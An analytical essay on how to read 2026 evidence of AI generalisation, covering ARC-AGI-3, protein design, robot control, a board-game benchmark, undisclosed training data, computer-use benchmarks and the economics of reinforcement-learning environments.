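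Astra also compares well with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. With the memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is a demanding baseline because it excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

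It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were. OpenAI states that its changes to the harness do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement does not cover the training data, which the company keeps secret. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones, much as DeepSeek builds its own environments. The format suits reinforcement learning well because a program can tell when a player has completed a level. Developers had about five months between the benchmark's launch and Astra's release to build such games and train on them. Astra may also have a better base model, because OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026.

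ARC Prize sees the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call Astra an artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### Designing proteins

Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein in the body. Designing a new protein that does this usually takes several specialised programs. One generates a shape that should fit the target, another chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts which candidates are worth making.

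*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those interactions. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets.

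According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes for this test, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for generating shapes, reported 19%.

The comparison is rough, because success depends heavily on the target and on how strictly candidates are screened. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) breaks down the 35 successes by target: 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1. If each target had an equal share of the designs, success rates ranged from under 2% to about 28%. A different choice of targets could easily have doubled or halved the average.

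In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of antibodies that already bound to a target. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, 70% bound. This task is easier because the original antibodies already work, but the models designed the sequences themselves, which they had left to specialised programs in the first experiment.

Results on the computer benchmarks are also mixed. On MotifBench, which tests building a protein around a fixed piece of structure, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model behind the laboratory designs, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The models remain weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. Memorised material may also have raised some of the benchmark scores.

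A general-purpose model thus came fairly close to matching a specialised model at the task the specialised model was built for. But the task was not wholly new to the general-purpose model. Scientific writing contains a lot of biochemistry, and much of the design process was writing and running code, which OpenAI's models have certainly been trained to do. The result might show that programming skill, combined with wide knowledge, is useful for more tasks than one would expect.

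### Driving a humanoid robot

Controlling robots had seemed an unlikely task for a language model. Developers usually train specialised models to do it, using recordings of robots at work. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) explains that Google's RT-2, for instance, started as a language model that could interpret images and then learned from 130,000 demonstrations.

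*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had models without that kind of preparation for the test control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model worked through a coding agent. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tested it on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

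GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus, fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and walking, which every model managed in every attempt. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

The models did worst at ordinary housework. Together, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Most adults could do both easily. The models were better at working out a sum and moving beads to show the answer than at picking up a sock, perhaps because cloth and slippery plates are hard to handle with code written in advance.

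A model's score in one robot test is weak evidence of how it would perform with different controls. In July, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. Anthropic concluded that frontier models at the time could not control a humanoid without such a controller.

Language models now also compete with specialised systems in robotics. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation firm Playground, reports that language models hold the top two places in the firm's index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. It had risen eight points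 over the previous year. Most tasks with real robots are still unsolved.

Williams notes that Astra is also too slow for most robot work, because it pauses for seconds before each movement, and that it is far too large to run on board a robot. Its advantage over specialised systems is in deciding what to do, and may disappear when the robot has to react quickly, such as when a cup starts to fall.

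Williams says people became interested in Astra as a robot controller because its skill at operating computers and making 3D models suggested better spatial reasoning. If OpenAI trained it only on those tasks, its robot control is an impressive case of transfer. But OpenAI could also have trained it on robot tasks, since it has robotics staff, one of whom set Astra up with a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

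### A board game that takes practice

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it for EBR-bench because few people write about it, it needs little spatial reasoning, and players get much better with practice. In the current test, described in Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times, keeping notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. The model has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but must discover the objectives itself.

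In July 2026, frontier models played an unfamiliar board game poorly. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that their scores stayed flat even over 30 games, far below an experienced player's score of 20 objectives.

Careless play in the game causes "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, about halfway between. They also tried few kinds of deck, although most of their games did not count and they were free to experiment. When Epoch gave them a player's strategy guide, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

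Epoch read this as evidence that models were still fairly limited by their training data. Epoch had given them code and better software without much effect, so the harness was probably not the main problem.

Within about two months, however, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI, by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full effect, and the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch then banned the card because it let players skip most of the strategy the test was supposed to measure.

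Epoch reports that, as of early December, frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. Its human results come from 13 people who finished the experiment, out of 15 recruited through the benchmark's creators. Each had up to 60 paid hours. The group is small, and its members are probably keener on games than most people, which makes the models' results more impressive.

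A higher score is not the same as learning from experience, since a stronger model might just play better from the first game. Epoch separates the two by running the model again with only two games, both of which count. The learning score is

$$\text{best of the last two games out of ten} - \text{best of two games with no practice}$$

In July these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Models have therefore started to learn from practice, at least in this game, though Epoch calls the improvement modest.

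They have also improved at Slay the Spire, a much better-known card game. Epoch says that by October models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though a few months earlier they could barely beat it.

### The problem of undisclosed training data

Burnham admitted that outsiders cannot tell how unusual a task is for a model if they do not know its training data. Success at a seemingly new task is therefore weaker evidence of broad ability than it looks.

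Suppose that a broadly able model has a 90% chance of passing some new test. A narrow model also has a 90% chance if its training included similar tasks, but only 5% if it did not. Let *q* be the probability that the training did include them. A pass is then more likely from the broad model than from the narrow one by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9q + 0.05(1-q)}$$

If we are certain that the training data contained no similar tasks, this factor is 18. A 10% chance that it contained some lowers the factor to 6.7, and a 50% chance lowers it to 1.9, so even a modest suspicion about the data removes most of the result's value.

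Outsiders have little basis for estimating *q*, but they occasionally learn something by testing models. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could predict it, but not when Tu shuffled the sequence. They could also predict it for 56 proteins first made public in August 2026, so they had not just memorised the answers. Fable did better than every open protein model in the comparison.

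Tu attributes Claude's win over specialised protein models to its having received much the same training as they had. Someone who knew only that a chatbot had beaten those models might have credited general intelligence. A general-purpose model can have specialised training in many fields, which is what Burnham's contingent world would look like from outside.

Tu found no sign of such training in GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol. This strengthens OpenAI's protein results as evidence of transfer, but they are not conclusive, because a developer could train a model to design protein shapes with code without showing it millions of natural sequences.

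New tests only partly solve the problem, because even a secret or recently invented game may resemble hundreds that a model has practised. How unfamiliar a game is depends on how much it differs from the training games, and it is not clear how to measure that difference even with full access to the training data.

Failures are hard to interpret too. Sol seemed almost unable to learn ARC-AGI-3's rules until OpenAI changed how it remembered its moves. Epoch's July result seemed to show that models could not cope with an unfamiliar game, but soon afterwards Astra found the best trick in it. The scores don't show whether models had become better at generalising or OpenAI had trained Astra on something closer to the game.

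Epoch's learning scores partly avoid this difficulty. A model that had practised similar board games in training should play better both with and without the eight practice games, so much of that advantage would cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. A gain of five objectives from practice is therefore harder to explain by hidden training than a high score is. A developer could still have trained the model to take notes and use them over many attempts, but that skill would be useful in almost any unfamiliar job.

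## Computer use and the limits of practice environments

A model can play a board game as often as its developer likes, restarting each time, but much valuable work cannot be practised this way. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the laboratories' bet, Dwarkesh Patel argues that this limits what training on checkable tasks can achieve. His main example is computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen with a mouse and keyboard. Models have become much better at it in 2026, so it provides a test of his argument.

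### Why checking is not enough

Patel asks why agents improved more slowly at jobs such as ordering the right item or submitting a tax form than at programming, even though success at these jobs is easy to check. He accepts that models see little good visual data in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up as much room as a million tokens of text, but he thinks people underrate another cause.

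A skill must also be what Patel calls "grindable", meaning that the model can attempt the task many times in parallel, in a simulator that always starts from the same state and responds in the same way. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying out its checkout. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has already blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that live sites require logins and limit how fast visitors can make requests, and that developers cannot reset them.

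Models need all these attempts because they learn so little from each one. A developer can make up for this by building a replica of a website for the model to practise on. Patel sees no equivalent for building a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The outcome may take months or years, and nobody can repeat the work a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. To become good at such work, a model would have to carry over skills it had practised elsewhere, or learn far more from each experience.

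Patel has little direct evidence that skills won't carry over. He quotes Dario Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and takes this to suggest that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long tasks. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since it was about how much text a model can handle at once.

### How far computer use had come

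Computer use was already improving quickly when Patel wrote. The main benchmark, OSWorld, dates from April 2024. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a corrected version that its makers released in July 2025. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while new emails arrive that change what it has to do.

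| Model | Reported | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, jobs completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 62.9% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA | August 2026 | 86.2% | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | | | 65.7%* |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | | | 70.2%* |
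| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | | 72.6%* |

The asterisks mark scores on a subset of jobs that work without internet access. The first row comes from the tracking site gentic.news and the last three from OpenAI.

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, not the share of jobs it completed. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a job counts as completed only if the agent passes all of its checkpoints, of which there are about 27 on average. OpenAI's announcement gives no completion rate. On the leaderboard in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, the best completion rate is 32.0%, although the best partial scores are above 75%. Steel.dev warns that its entries mix different releases, step limits and graders.

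Even so, Astra scored almost seven points higher than Sol and took about 40 minutes per job in OpenAI's simulations, down from 75. Models were already good at short jobs before Patel's essay, and have since come noticeably closer to finishing long ones.

### Did replicas cause the gains?

Patel expected rapid progress once models could build faithful copies of applications themselves, and researchers had already begun using them this way. In March, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) described having GPT-5.2 program a working copy of a website from screenshots. *Fara-1.5* (2026) used a coding agent to build six detailed environments, including an email service and a marketplace, for tasks that require a login or cannot be undone. *MintAct* (2026) trained on about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated environments.

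CUA-Gym provides the clearest evidence of what such practice achieves. Its environments include 94 web replicas and 16 desktop applications, with about 10,900 tasks used for training. One coding agent plans each replica, another programs it, and a third clicks through every control and reports faults. For each task, one agent then creates the starting state and a finished state, while another writes the grader without seeing how the first agent built those states.

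Reinforcement learning raised the smaller of two models from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. The smaller model had first been trained to imitate successful runs by Claude, but it scored only about 53% after that, so its gain came from reinforcement learning. Training on more practice tasks also produced higher scores.

It is less clear that the *replicas* were responsible. The smaller model gained most on spreadsheets, a code editor and jobs spanning several applications. The spreadsheet program and the editor are desktop software, which a developer can install on many machines without building a replica. On WebArena, a browser benchmark whose sites were not among the training replicas, the two models gained only 3.7 and 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once, so the 2.0-point gain could easily be chance.

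Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by training a model to imitate Claude's successful runs. With 3,000 runs, using 80 replicas instead of ten improved the OSWorld-Verified score modestly. Doubling the runs to 6,000 across the 80 replicas helped considerably more. They conclude that more data cannot make up for a lack of variety, but they did not test this by training on 6,000 runs from ten replicas.

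*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes practice on a far larger scale, with about 40,000 checkable tasks and tens of thousands of environments running at once. The model scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for the earlier Qwen3.7, and completed 18.5% of OSWorld 2.0 jobs, compared with 2.5%. But it had also learned from human demonstrations and stronger models' runs, and the last round of reinforcement learning raised its score on a separate set of tasks only from 0.734 to 0.770. XLANG Lab also makes OSWorld, and the training tasks in which the agent must question a simulated user follow OSWorld 2.0's design.

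OpenAI has not said how it trained Astra for computer use. Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, while Sol scored 76.9%. Better vision could explain part of Astra's improvement in computer use, which would be as consistent with the shortage of visual data as with grindability.

So the timing supports Patel, but the evidence that replicas caused the gains is patchy. Even if they did, the gains would not be evidence for or against transfer, because the benchmarks tested computer use, which the models would already have practised. The small gain on WebArena, where the sites were new, is more informative and suggests modest transfer at best.

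The tests, like the training, rely on replica websites. OSWorld 2.0 runs on 31 of them, partly because live sites block bots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own replicas leave out login procedures, slow connections and rare server failures, so an agent could do well in training and on the test and still struggle on the live web.

The mistakes agents made in *OSWorld 2.0* favour the optimists. The paper reports that agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and finished without checking their work, but rarely failed at clicking or coding. Training on office tasks appeared to correct some of the same faults in Surge AI's model, so a developer may not need a replica of every website to fix them.

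### The price of practice

Building environments has become a business. Barber and Denain quote about $20,000 for a replica of an ordinary website, and one of their interviewees put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. The start-up Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Mercor, a large supplier of training data, is buying the environment builder Deeptune, according to Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training*.

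For a large developer, the replica is not the main expense. Suppose a $300,000 copy supports 500 tasks at $1,000 each. The company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so the total would be

$$\$300{,}000 + 500 \times (\$1{,}000 + \$2{,}400) = \$2.0 \text{ million}$$

and the replica would account for 15% of it. If models can write good replicas themselves, even that share shrinks. Quality is the harder problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers produce buggy websites that are useless for training. For Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftwareGym*, the danger is too few applications, because a model may overfit to the ones it practises on. They generated 182, which passed 91.5% of test tasks on average.

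Estimates of total spending differ widely. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion a year, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts the company's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars, growing three to five times into 2026. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market's size. Either sum is small beside the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

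Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending shows developers do not expect models to learn on the job soon. The same point is behind his later question to Amodei about Slack and Excel. But a company might pay for practice simply because teaching a common skill once costs less than having every copy of the model learn it again for each customer.

Start-ups are also trying to expand what a model can practise. E.env builds tasks from real market data, although trading is on Patel's list of skills that resist simulation. A developer can replay past prices, but the record doesn't include how other traders would have reacted to the model's orders. This hardly matters for small trades, but it matters much more for a trial or an election, which consists almost entirely of other people's reactions.

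### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model can learn little from each attempt, and that reinforcement learning offers 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

In pretraining, the model finds out the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token among the 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities takes about 16 bits, but text is fairly predictable, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result carries

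$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is one half and only 0.29 when *p* is 5%. For an attempt of *L* tokens, pretraining therefore offers about $3L/H(p)$ times as much information per token. With an even chance of success, that is 30,000 times for a 10,000-token mathematics solution and 3 million times for an agentic job of a million tokens. A month-long project would yield at most one bit a month.

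Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will produce less breadth than pretraining did. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had individually chosen, which is why early GPT models repeatedly surprised their developers. He expects fewer surprises of this kind from reinforcement learning.

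This hypothesis is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Ord points out that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, whereas knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of little use. Partial credit also adds a little information. A score based on 27 equal checkpoints has 28 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 28$, or about 4.8 bits.

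More importantly, a useful habit may take very few bits to teach. The training update that Zhu and colleagues compressed to less than a kilobyte still improved results in other subjects. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, which could have supplied up to 660 kilobytes of information. That is plenty for teaching habits such as checking one's work, but very little for teaching contract law. Unlike R1-Zero, the Atari agents had no pretrained knowledge to apply such habits to. The small amount of information that practice supplies is therefore a better reason to doubt that it can teach a new subject than to doubt that its lessons will transfer.

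### Learning on the job

Patel gives two replies to his own argument. Models may learn from data about a million times less efficiently than people, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A $2 million programme that teaches a model to use a popular application costs two cents for each of 100 million users.

The same programme would cost ten laboratories $200,000 each. Patel thinks most jobs involve many skills that only a few people need. His December 2025 essay describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replies that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel argues that a human assistant wouldn't need a custom training run for that task or the next one.

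The other reply is that a model might learn such things within a session, without any change to its weights. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience will eventually fit into the model's context. One obstacle is memory, since each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes in Llama 3 70B, an older open model. At a million tokens per hour of video, 1,000 hours of recorded work would need 320 terabytes.

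Newer designs store far less, and agents already work with less than a full record. Qwen-CUA keeps at most 20 screenshots in context and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. Astra can take notes and search its earlier work. In EBR-bench, models with notes have begun to improve from one game to the next, but only modestly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, goes further and attributes many of the failures to a lack of good tools. He was answering a June 2025 essay in which Patel complained that models forget what they learn about a user's preferences once a session ends. Mowshowitz suggests giving the model worked examples at the start and writing the reason for a decision into the code so that the model sees it later.

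Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about computer use. Patel had worried that an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done a tax return correctly. Mowshowitz replies that a tax return breaks down into small steps that a developer can check and train separately. *OSWorld 2.0* counts somewhat against this, because its agents handled individual steps well but lost track of the whole task. Among the models compared by task length, none finished a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. But those results are from June, and better notes might fix this kind of failure.

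Patel wants the lessons stored in the model's weights, so that they outlast the session and help other users. Companies already do this where millions of people supply the same kind of feedback. Cursor's code-completion model learns which suggested edits programmers accept from more than 400 million requests a day, far more feedback than one user supplies in a week at work.

On-policy self-distillation might help. After a model has built up experience in its context over a long session, the developer trains a fresh copy, without that context, to make the same predictions on real problems. This gives feedback on every token and doesn't need a program to check the answer, but it does need a way to tell good experience from bad. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says current models are worse than people at two parts of learning this way: checking themselves reliably and learning enough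 from each example.

Patel also describes a more speculative method called dreaming. The model would build its own simulation of a user's work and practise in it, much as EfficientZero, a game-playing system, learned Atari games from two hours of play by simulating many more moves internally. This would allow repeated practice on some work that doesn't currently permit it. But Atari games follow fixed rules, and a model that misunderstood how a company's customers behave would practise on simulated customers who behave differently from the real ones.
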